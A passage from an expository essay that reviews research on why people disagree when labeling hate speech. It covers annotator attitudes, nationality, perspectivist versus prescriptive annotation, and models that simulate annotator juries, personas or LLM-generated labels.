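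Some of this contrast comes from the choice of posts. One of the five argued that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal because Italians once suffered similar treatment. Someone who denies racial inequality will probably agree with that post, and people seldom call a statement racist if they agree with it. The scale and the rating task therefore partly measure the same thing. The second study used 571 posts, 173 annotators and shorter questions about attitudes. Annotators with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the association was weaker.

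Sap and colleagues expected white participants to find posts in African American English more offensive, but ratings did not differ significantly by race in either study. In the larger set of posts, conservatives rated those in the dialect as more offensive and more racist, especially when a post contained a reclaimed form of the n-word. Thus, people who were lenient about anti-Black posts could also be strict about posts in a dialect associated with Black speakers.

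Politics therefore doesn't make a person consistently strict or lenient. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to label content as hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14. A single severity score for each annotator, as in the Rasch model, would hide these reversals.

### Five English-speaking countries

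Nationality is another possible source of disagreement. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts labeled by 1,061 annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. For each post, five annotators from each country chose hate or not hate, and the majority decided that country's label.

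All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. One post from Singapore complained that Malays act "holier than thou". The Australian and British majorities called it hate speech, but the Singaporean majority did not.

A panel of five is small, so even two panels from the same country would sometimes disagree. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random panels of five from the 25 annotators who had labeled each post. These panels agreed on 81% of posts on average, compared with 78.8% for the average pair of countries. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it amounts to about two posts in every hundred, while the difference for Singapore and South Africa was seven in every hundred. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of nationality,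 because the random panels mixed people from all five countries.

The recruitment also makes Singapore's results hard to interpret. Its labels differed most from those of the other countries, and it was the only country where the researchers recruited through a platform called Tictag. Some of the gap may come from the kind of people who work on Tictag.

People within each country disagreed considerably. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States, well below the usual standards. Two of the researchers examined 400 posts on which the countries differed and judged the likely reason. They attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjectivity, such as personal opinions on divisive topics. Many of these reasons could also divide people within the same country.

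### Disagreement inside the targeted group

Reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether a community shares a view, because outsiders often defer to its members about them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* recruited 21 people through professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each annotator chose a slur that their community has reclaimed, and six to nine people labeled 100 posts for each slur. They said how each post used the word and whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech, first assuming that the post's author belonged to the group and then assuming the author didn't.

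Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low on every question:

| Question | Homophobic slur | Anti-Black slur | Sexist slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

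The negative figure may not reflect wide disagreement. If nearly everyone would report an outsider who uses the anti-Black slur, a few dissenting votes are enough to push alpha to zero or below. The other figures are harder to explain this way, since they stay low for all three slurs and for questions on which people had more reason to differ.

Some annotators understood the posts differently. One read a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another saw only nonsense. The researchers also interviewed seven of the annotators. One interviewee, who is trans, did not reclaim the homophobic slur because they felt it belonged more to gay men who are not trans. A platform that recruited this person as an LGBTQ+ reviewer would have missed that distinction.

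The study is small and makes no claim that its results generalize. No outsiders labeled the same posts, so it can't show whether members of a community agree with each other more than outsiders do. Annotators saw the posts without any information about their authors, so some of the disagreement might disappear on a real platform, where they could look at a profile or the rest of a conversation. On the other hand, the annotators were alike in education and profession, and a broader sample of each community might well disagree more.

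*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found a similar split. The researchers chose three annotators for each dialect, all aged between 20 and 31, so that they would share the background of the comments they judged. In one dialect group, one annotator still called 33% of the comments sexist while another called 55% sexist.

### The ecological fallacy

A group may find certain posts more hateful on average without every member doing so. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring something about an individual from the average of a group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, give the example of white annotators, who may on average be more likely to call African American English toxic, although this needn't hold for any particular white annotator.

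Suppose 70% of a targeted group would call a certain post hateful, compared with 55% of everyone else. Now pick one person from each group at random:

- The member calls it hateful and the outsider does not: 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5%
- The outsider calls it hateful and the member does not: 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5%
- They agree: the remaining 52%

When a member of the targeted group and an outsider disagree, the outsider is the one who objects about a third of the time. Two members of the targeted group will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.70 × 0.30), not much less than the 48% for a member and an outsider. Despite the 15-point gap between the groups, a person's group is a poor guide to their answer.

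The measured gaps are often smaller than this. Sap and colleagues found that Black participants rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than white participants did, by 0.30 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would rate the posts as more offensive than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) also reports only a mild tendency for annotators to see more hate in posts against their own group, and not for every group.

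Other research suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from the posts. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels for sexism. Annotators' demographics and random error made up the other 8%. Ping and colleagues found that differences between posts accounted for only 19%, probably because all their posts came from collections of hate speech. People agree more easily when some posts are plainly harmless.

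Demographic patterns can also fail to carry over from one sample to the next. *Who and What?* (2026) split the annotators of D3CODE, a dataset of judgments about offensive language, into two halves and analyzed them separately. Care for others, a moral value, was the only trait that predicted judgments by itself in both halves; age, gender and country did not. Across the two analyses, roughly 40% of the effects retained in the models were combinations of a trait with particular wording, though some of these appeared in only one half. Such combinations fit the reversal that Sap and colleagues found among conservatives, whose leniency depended on what they were reading. Xu and Jurgens also cite research in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did.

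Group membership is still useful evidence when nothing else is known about a person, because the group average is then the best available guess. But it may add little once a researcher has a record of how that person labeled earlier posts. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic data did not significantly improve predictions of individual annotators' labels.

### Choosing reviewers

In the example above, a single reviewer from the targeted group would express the group's majority view 70% of the time. A majority vote among five members would do so 84% of the time, but it would hide the views of the 30% of the group who disagree. A platform that wants to know what the group thinks has to ask several members and record how they split. It also has to decide which group is relevant. Lee and colleagues note that Singapore has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, so a panel of Singaporeans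 might include nobody from the group that a post attacks.

Small average gaps between groups add up over many decisions, so excluding the targeted group from the workforce would shift the results considerably, even though nobody could reliably guess a reviewer's identity from a single decision. If a platform made 10,000 judgments on posts like the one in the example, a team of only outsiders would call them hateful about 5,500 times, and a team from the targeted group about 7,000 times.

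Recruiting reviewers by identity alone also leaves their attitudes to chance, and attitudes are the strongest known predictors of their decisions. Two reviewers of the same race can hold opposite views on free speech or on whether racism is still a problem, and those views will affect their decisions on anti-Black posts more than their race does. Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers collect annotators' attitudes and demographics and report both with the dataset. A platform could do the same with its reviewers, but it would then have to decide whether someone who scores high on the racist beliefs scale should judge anti-Black posts.

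## Is the disagreement a difference of viewpoint or a mistake?

When two reviewers with opposite views on racism disagree about an anti-Black post, a platform can treat the split as a difference of opinion or conclude that one of them is wrong. Premise 2 of the argument for keeping people in the loop, that disagreement is not mere error, favors the first option. Many annotation researchers now accept some form of this premise. Critics reply that it treats racism as a matter of taste.

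### Perspectivism

Perspectivists hold that people who build datasets should treat variation between annotators as information. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish a weak version of this view from a strong one. In the weak version, developers collect labels from many people but then reduce them to a single label, for example by a vote that gives reliable annotators more weight. In the strong version, developers keep all the labels when training and testing the model.

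*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how different audiences judge political images, presents the same distinction as one about truth. Weak perspectivists believe that there is a correct answer and that some annotators come closer to it, while strong perspectivists believe that several valid answers coexist. But a developer could keep every label to study how prejudice affects annotators, without thinking the prejudiced labels are valid.

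One piece of evidence for perspectivism is that split votes follow patterns. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of offensive language, found that posts with low agreement still help to train a classifier, which would be surprising if annotators had labeled them at random. But patterns don't show that both sides are right. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Sap and colleagues found that people with racist beliefs tend to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, and because that tendency is systematic, a model could learn it too.

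Low agreement doesn't show that a disagreement is a difference of viewpoint, either. Basile and colleagues note that doctors also disagree, citing a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, and they recommend keeping multiple labels in medicine too. But the tumor is the same whichever pathologist looks at it, so people can agree poorly even when there is a fact to get right. Basile and colleagues list distinguishing subjectivity from error as an open problem.

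In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) are sympathetic to perspectivism but argue that researchers usually don't state the limits of acceptable disagreement. An annotator could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Few hate speech researchers say which labels would be as clearly wrong. Fleisig and colleagues also warn against assuming that the outvoted annotator is the biased one. Someone from the targeted group may be far from the average because they understand the post better than the others do, in which case the average reflects prejudice.

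### Offence and hate

Cercas Curry and colleagues use social norms to find the limits. They regard offence as a personal reaction, and only the person concerned knows how offended they are. An American, for example, is more likely than a European to be offended by someone burning the US flag. Racism, sexism and other "isms", by contrast, rely on stereotypes that a society shares, which a researcher can catalogue without asking how any particular reader feels. On this view, a post that contains such a stereotype is hate speech whether or not it offends the reader.

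The most useful examples from Cercas Curry and colleagues are stereotypes that sound kind. Someone who takes no offence at the claim that women need to be protected may label it harmless, although it suggests that women are inferior. They would say that this annotator has missed something. They add that people often fail to recognize a prejudice they have never experienced, and cite research in which white annotators were worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. They recommend that researchers use separate labels for hate and offence, recruit annotators with relevant experience, and let annotators say when they lack it.

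The distinction explains how two people can agree on what a post says and still differ over how upsetting it is. It is less helpful when they disagree about what the post says. Recruiting people with relevant experience doesn't always resolve the disagreement, since the Black, queer and female annotators in the study of reclaimed slurs agreed poorly with each other. Cercas Curry and colleagues also concede that norms are unclear in borderline cases, which researchers often work on. Annotators disagree most about these cases, so the norm is least clear when a platform most needs it.

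The stereotype test also differs from the rules that platforms enforce. Meta forbids direct attacks, and a call to burn down a mosque is plainly an attack on Muslims even though it contains no stereotype. The claim about women does contain a stereotype but is hard to call a direct attack. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that a statement can be hateful whether or not a given forum should allow it. They make a strong case that an annotator can be wrong about racism, but that doesn't settle what a platform should remove.

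### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of annotation by what annotators are asked to do. Descriptive annotation asks people what they think, so differences between their answers are part of what the researcher wants to measure. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a rule, so a difference means someone misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap. A researcher studying public opinion needs descriptive labels, while a company training a classifier to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones.

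To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK and divided them at random into three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers had picked tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
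| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

On average, two people disagreed about 26% of the tweets in the descriptive group and 6% in the prescriptive group. Disagreement was about three-quarters lower in the prescriptive group, even though the researchers had chosen divisive tweets. The short definition, which said that hate speech is abuse that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it, made no such difference, much like Twitter's definition in the German study by Ross and colleagues.

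The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the guidelines alone, because the prescriptive group, unlike the control group, was also told to disregard personal feelings. It doesn't guarantee similar results elsewhere either, as the moderate agreement in the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues shows. And high agreement doesn't mean the rule is good, since 20 people can apply a bad rule consistently.

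Suppose a user posts "Women need to be protected". The correct label depends on the task:

- **Personal opinion:** Some readers will find the post hateful because it treats women as weak, and others will find it caring. Everyone who reports their own opinion honestly has answered correctly.
- **The control group's definition:** The post is not hate speech. It concerns a protected group, but it isn't abusive.
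- **A rule against sexist stereotypes:** The post breaks the rule. Cercas Curry and colleagues quote a definition from the European Institute for Gender Equality under which sexism includes stereotyped beliefs about the nature and roles of women and men.

Whether annotators hate the post or find it sweet, they should answer "no" under the control group's definition and "yes" under the rule against stereotypes. With enough examples, each rule could produce high agreement among the annotators using it, and the two groups would then agree on opposite labels.

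Even when the rule is fixed, the wording of the question affects how people answer. Fleisig and colleagues describe research in which people judged, for example, whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that a rule had been broken than that the relevant features were present, perhaps because they were thinking of the penalty. If the same holds for hate speech, a platform that trains a classifier on factual labels, such as "contains a slur against a group", will enforce its rules more strictly than its annotators would.

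### Five causes and their remedies

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, studied why annotators disagreed about 2,574 tweets on covid-19, US elections and Black Lives Matter. Five online workers had labeled each tweet as offensive or not, and at least one had dissented. A linguist then read each tweet and judged the likely cause of the disagreement: subjectivity in 66% of cases, ambiguity such as sarcasm or metaphor in 20%, missing information in 14%, and carelessness in only 0.5%.

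These figures involve a lot of guesswork. Nobody asked the workers why they chose their labels, and the linguist inferred personal bias largely from a tweet's divisive topic. About 40% of the tweets had more than one likely cause, and only the first counted. A second linguist who classified 200 tweets agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.59). Carelessness is especially easy to underestimate, because a careless label looks wrong only when the right answer is obvious. The dataset's creators had also already excluded unreliable workers.

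For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three experts labeled English Reddit comments with the surrounding thread in view, recording whom each comment was about and what it implied. They then went back over 47 comments and compared their answers to examine where they had disagreed. Depending on the question, they had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and counted different but equally correct answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% on every question. For example, one comment on the earthquakes in Turkey mentioned harm to Muslim Turks and also criticized President Erdoğan, and the annotators had recorded different parts of it.

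Most of the remaining differences were interpretations that the other annotators accepted as reasonable. But the experts had already agreed that these 47 comments had a toxic implication, so the results are more about what a comment means than whether it is hateful. Colleagues may also be generous about each other's interpretations. Still, they found errors in 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question, which suggests that even careful annotators make mistakes that an outsider would miss.

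Disagreement about the post on protecting women could have at least five causes, and they need different remedies:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | An annotator clicks the wrong label | Training, and test posts with obvious answers |
| Vague rule | The policy bans "demeaning" posts without saying whether kind-sounding stereotypes count | A clearer rule with examples |
| Missing context | The annotator can't see that the post replies to a report on domestic violence | Showing the whole thread |
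| Unknown intent | The author may be mocking people who say such things | More context, or asking the author |
| Different values | People disagree about whether a platform should forbid kind-sounding stereotypes | A political choice |

The wrong remedy for disagreement can do harm. Some researchers remove annotators who often disagree with the majority, but this excludes people with minority views as well as careless ones. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking instead whether each annotator's own labels are consistent. Training can't make up for missing instructions. According to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), some annotation tasks list the available labels without explaining how to interpret them.

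Researchers also shouldn't assume that the remaining disagreement reflects values. Sap and colleagues found strong links between annotators' attitudes and their ratings, but *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* found no correlation between measured attitudes and labels, although ethnicity appeared to matter.

### Intent and context

Platforms' rules often depend on intent, but most of the research datasets used to train classifiers do not capture it well. Wang, Koneru and colleagues reviewed both the rules and the datasets in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). Like Meta's rules on slurs, TikTok's definition of hate speech in May 2024 referred to intent, covering content that "intends to or does attack" people over protected attributes. Of 42 papers describing datasets of abusive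 content, 20 mentioned intent in the annotation process, 15 gave annotators context such as the conversation or the user's profile, 14 asked them to identify the target, and only three did all of these.

The review gives the example of someone who threatens to kill a housemate for leaving the dishes again. ToxicBERT, a classifier from 2020, flags this as a threat. Most people would recognize the exaggeration from the text alone, and current LLMs generally can too. But the words "Women need to be protected" don't show whether the author is sincere, so a person who sees only those words has to guess, just as a model does. A human reviewer helps judge intent only if the platform gives the reviewer more information than the model, or if the reviewer uses the same information better.

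Wang, Koneru and colleagues mention privacy and annotator fatigue as drawbacks of providing more context, and warn that agreement may fall because people interpret the same context differently. The annotators for ToxiREX saw whole threads in six languages, yet their agreement (kappa) on whether a comment might be toxic ranged from 0.32 to 0.60. That study had no comparison group without context, so it can't show whether the threads helped.

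The review also suggests asking users to state their purpose when they post. Users could lie, but a reviewer would at least have a statement to compare with the rest of the conversation. A platform could instead drop intent from its rules and judge posts only by their effects. This would remove one cause of disagreement but make it harder to protect people who repeat a slur to condemn it.

### What dataset creators do with split votes

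Most datasets don't contain enough information to separate these causes. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages.

| Practice | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settle split votes by simple majority | 48 | 36% |
| Bring in annotators from outside the original group | 27 | 20% |
| Discard posts with split votes | 9 | 7% |
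| Settle split votes in a meeting | 8 | 6% |
| Do not report annotators' demographics | 78 | 58% |
| Report no quality checks, or report them unclearly | 69 | 51% |
| Give no definition of what annotators are looking for | 23 | 17% |

A majority vote settles the label without revealing why people disagreed. Discarding disputed posts is worse in one respect, because the classifier is then trained and tested on few of the borderline posts that cause trouble on a real platform. Wang, Caines and Hutchings prefer meetings, in which annotators can explain their answers. A meeting can expose a misreading quickly, but Basile and colleagues note that group debates intimidate some people, so an apparent consensus may reflect only the views of the most confident.

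Only three of the 135 datasets report annotators' political leanings, which makes it nearly impossible to check whether different values explain the disagreements in the rest. Often it is also unclear whether annotators were supposed to give an opinion or apply a rule. Röttger and colleagues examined 11 English datasets and found two that fit neither description, including the one that supplied the tweets for their experiment. Its annotators received a brief definition that depended partly on what they thought the tweet's author intended. A two-to-one vote in such a dataset could be a difference of opinion or a mistake, and the labels alone can't show which.

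### Disagreement about the rule

Röttger and colleagues think detailed guidelines have the advantage that people can read and object to them. A standard that emerges from thousands of votes is much harder to object to. They also warn that whoever writes the guidelines may disregard minority views if marginalized people have no part in the process.

Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of ways to decide whose views count, from democratic to expert-driven. They argue that medical labels need doctors' judgment, while a community's norms need the views of all its members. Hate speech policy involves both kinds of question. Only some people know that a particular phrase is a coded insult, so a platform should ask them. But well-informed people can disagree about whether the platform should forbid kind-sounding stereotypes, and training annotators won't settle that question.

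Premise 2 is therefore more convincing about choosing a rule than about applying one. If a platform forbids only abusive posts, a reviewer who removes "Women need to be protected" because it is demeaning has made a mistake, even if their opinion of the post is reasonable. Clear guidelines can make such mistakes rarer without changing anyone's mind about what the platform should forbid. The 20 people in the prescriptive group gave matching labels 94% of the time, but they were not asked whether they agreed with the rule.

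## Can a model represent people's disagreement in their place?

The objection to classifiers in premise 3 of the argument for keeping people in the loop is that a classifier reflects only one opinion. A model that predicted how different people would judge each post would weaken this objection. Disagreement alone would then not be enough reason to involve a person in each decision, though there might be other reasons.

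### Training on the split vote

A soft label keeps the split of votes on a post, such as 60% hateful, instead of a single answer. To train a model on soft labels, developers need to score its predictions against the split. They usually do this with cross-entropy:

loss = − Σ q(c) × log p(c)

Here q(c) is the share of annotators who chose label c, p(c) is the probability the model gives that label, and Σ means adding over all labels. Training adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible.

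Suppose six of ten annotators call a post hateful. A gold label turns this into 100% hateful, while a soft label keeps the 60%:

| Model's probability that the post is hateful | Loss with the gold label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Training on the soft label moves the model's prediction toward the actual split, because the loss is lowest when the model predicts 60%. With the gold label, the loss keeps falling as the model assigns that label a higher probability.

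Cross-entropy is less suitable for comparing finished models, because a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this post but 0 on a post that everyone agrees about. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on modeling disagreement, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. They dropped cross-entropy, citing its counterintuitive properties, and instead measured the distance between the predicted and actual splits.

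A model trained this way can predict that 40% of people will disagree with a verdict, but not which people. Gordon and colleagues argue that a developer making a decision usually needs to know who disagrees and why.

### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) keeps track of who gave each label by giving each annotator a separate output in the model. It uses the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab labeled by 18 people, with about three labels per post. A shared language model, BERT, converts each post into a list of numbers. Eighteen small output layers each predict one annotator's label from those numbers. During training, each label adjusts BERT and the output layer of the person who gave it, so the model learns to read posts from everyone's labels and learns each person's habits separately. For a new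 post, the model takes a vote of the 18 predictions.

The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. The 18-output model scored 59.5 at predicting the annotators' majority vote, compared with 57.3 for a standard model trained on majority votes. Training 18 separate models took seven times as long and gave a worse score, 53.5, because some annotators had labeled too few posts. The spread of the 18 predicted votes also tracked the annotators' disagreement better than the standard model's confidence did.

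This design needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators labeled about 4,800 posts each on average. Another dataset, labeled for emotions, had 82 annotators, some of whom contributed fewer than 100 labels. On that dataset, the multi-output model did worse than the standard one on four of six emotions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the problem by grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one output per group. This worked better than both majority voting and one output per annotator.

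### Simulated juries

Gordon and colleagues needed a method that would work with thousands of annotators, so they borrowed from recommender systems, which predict how someone will rate a film they haven't seen. Their model combines what it has learned about the comment, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. If it has only a few ratings from one person, it can draw on those of similar people. They trained it on the toxicity ratings, from 0 to 4, that Kumar and colleagues had collected.

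A verdict then takes five steps:

1. The operator describes who should fill the seats on a jury of 12. The description can depend on the topic, for example by reserving six seats for women when a post mentions #MeToo.
2. The system randomly picks 12 annotators from the dataset who fit the description.
3. It predicts how each of them would rate the comment.
4. It averages the 12 predictions.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 100 juries and takes the median of their scores. A score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

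Taking the median prevents one unusual jury from deciding the outcome. The system also reports how many of the juries would have reached the opposite verdict.

On comments outside its training data, the jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction, was off by 0.90. A version given the annotators' groups but not who they were was off by 0.81, so less than a third of the improvement came from group membership. The standard classifier's error was larger for Black annotators' ratings, at 1.12, and the jury model reduced this to 0.65.

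An error of 0.61 is still large when a rating of 1 separates toxic from harmless, and the model will often get a single juror's vote wrong. Predicted averages are more accurate, off by only 0.27 points for groups of ten annotators who had rated the same comment. But averaging only cancels out errors that point in different directions. If the model underestimates how strongly most Black jurors object to a certain phrase, adding more simulated Black jurors will not correct the error.

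The choice of jurors can also change the verdict. Suppose a model predicts that six jurors from one group would rate a comment 0.6 and six from another would rate it 1.3. The average is 0.95, so the comment stays up. Replacing one juror from the first group with one from the second raises the average to 1.01, and the comment counts as toxic. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest such change for any comment, and they recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries. In their test with moderators, the comments whose verdicts changed tended to be more contested. Two annotators disagreed on them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the others.

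### What a demographic profile adds

Each simulated juror is based on someone who has already rated comments. For everyone else, a platform has at most a demographic profile, and inferring a person's opinion from a group average risks the ecological fallacy.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tried to explain why profiles improve predictions in some studies but not others. They made 1,400 random training and test splits of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, always testing on comments and annotators that were not in the training data. For each split, they trained one model on the text alone and one that also had the annotators' demographics, then compared their ROC AUC.

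Demographics helped most when annotators mostly agreed in the training data but often disagreed in the test data. A model can learn a group's tendencies more easily from consistent labels, and those tendencies matter only where the text leaves room for disagreement. More training data helped too, as did having the same combinations of traits in both sets. When the researchers removed the "unclear" label and kept only "hateful" and "not hateful", disagreement in the test data no longer made a difference, probably because this removed most of the contested cases.

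In one favorable case, adding annotators' demographics raised the ROC AUC from 0.647 to 0.660. When the researchers shuffled the profiles so that annotators had someone else's traits, the ROC AUC fell to 0.645, which suggests that the real profiles were informative. In an unfavorable case, it was 0.923 with or without demographics.

Cai and Zafarani then built a model that relies on demographics only when the text leaves it unsure:

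final score = text score + α × demographic correction

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the uncertainty of the text-only prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, that uncertainty is 1 for a 50/50 prediction and about 0.29 for a 95/5 one. With the better of two language models, the method raised the ROC AUC from 0.871 to 0.874 on hate speech and from 0.716 to 0.757 on a smaller dataset about offensiveness. It avoids some harm from irrelevant demographics, but the benefit on hate speech is tiny.

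A person's earlier answers are much more informative than their demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that training LLMs on annotators' demographics did not significantly improve predictions of their labels, but training on their own past labels improved them by a relatively large margin. In the competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues, the winning team gave an LLM as many of each annotator's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographics had a negligible effect. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar method that used ten examples per annotator. Both teams predicted individual answers and then added them up to predict the split among annotators.

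Even so, predicting individuals' answers was hard. On a dataset about irony with 506 annotators, the winning system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Results were far better on a dataset about paraphrases, where the same four people had labeled every item and explained their choices. The best system's predictions were off by 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for the baseline. None of the four datasets was about hate speech, and every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data.

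In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) are more optimistic about profiles. They argue that earlier studies, including Orlikowski and colleagues', found no benefit because those studies looked at one trait at a time. Their own model learns from whole combinations of traits, such as age, race, education and politics. It treats two profiles as more alike when people with those profiles give the same label to the same post, and less alike when they don't. Its F1 score for individual hate speech labels was 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model with one output per annotator.

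Some of this improvement may come from recognizing individuals, since nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test also appeared in the training data, and a detailed profile may fit only one or two of them. In a second dataset, on toxicity, about a third of the test annotators were new, and F1 still rose from 0.543 to 0.645. But the model with one output per annotator has no trained output for new annotators, so it was bound to do badly on them. A fairer test would compare the new model with one given only the text, using annotators absent from both models' training data, as Cai and Zafarani did.

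### Asking an LLM to answer as someone else

Persona prompting requires no training. The operator tells an LLM to judge a post as, say, a Black woman with a college degree would. If this worked, a platform could learn how any group would judge a post at almost no cost, including groups that hardly appear in its data.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested the method on 23 open-weight models. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to five possible ratings with the ratings that real members of the group had given. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions match exactly. Confusing "not offensive at all" with "very offensive" lowers the score more than confusing two neighboring ratings.

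One comment in the offensiveness data was a complaint, with some swearing, about politicians telling women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which hid the women's disagreement. It scored 0.67, compared with 0.91 when it answered as a man. Four people are too few to judge a model by, but the overall results suggest a similar problem.

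Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a persona moved them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness ratings, where personas that combined two traits strengthened it further. Only models trained to follow instructions showed this pattern, so that training may be a cause. For a platform that wants to hear from the targets of hate speech, adding such a persona is therefore worse than using none.

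A model can become more accurate at detecting hate speech without representing how people disagree about it. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) tested three LLMs in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* and found that personas improved hate speech classification. But the simulated people did not match their real demographic counterparts, and different personas largely agreed with each other.

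An operator can also skip the personas and ask an LLM what share of people would call a post hateful. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried this on five datasets, including the Gab corpus, in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* Asking for a percentage worked much better than asking for a verdict ten times and counting the answers. Giving the model five labeled examples also helped on hate speech, though not on every task.

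They then compared ordinary LLMs with "reasoning" models, which developers had trained on problems with a single checkable answer. On posts where at least a third of annotators had disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer than the ordinary ones to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. On random posts, which people mostly agree about, they came closer in 62%. Training a model to settle on one answer may make it worse at recognizing disagreement. Ordinary models did better when told to think step by step, so reasoning itself may not be the problem.

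These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But *Beyond Hard Labels* (November 2026) describes recent research as finding that the disagreement LLMs produce only partly matches the disagreement among people, and that results differ between models.

### 278,000 TikTok comments

LLMs can also replace annotators earlier in the process, by labeling the posts that train a classifier. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues collected 278,000 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used an LLM to pick out the 25,974 that concerned immigration. The task was to distinguish hostility toward immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

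Six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 of the comments. In an early trial with a single question, their agreement was very low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.175. The researchers then split the task into two questions:

1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes or calls for deportation?

A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. Krippendorff's alpha for this combined label was 0.49 in a pilot and 0.43 in the main round. People agreed more on the first question than on the second, so they disagreed mostly about hostility rather than topic.

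GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions about all 25,974 comments. The researchers trained four small language models on the human labels and on GPT-5.2's, then tested them on comments that several people had labeled. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments:

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
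| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| Cost of labels | $316 | $4 | $28 |

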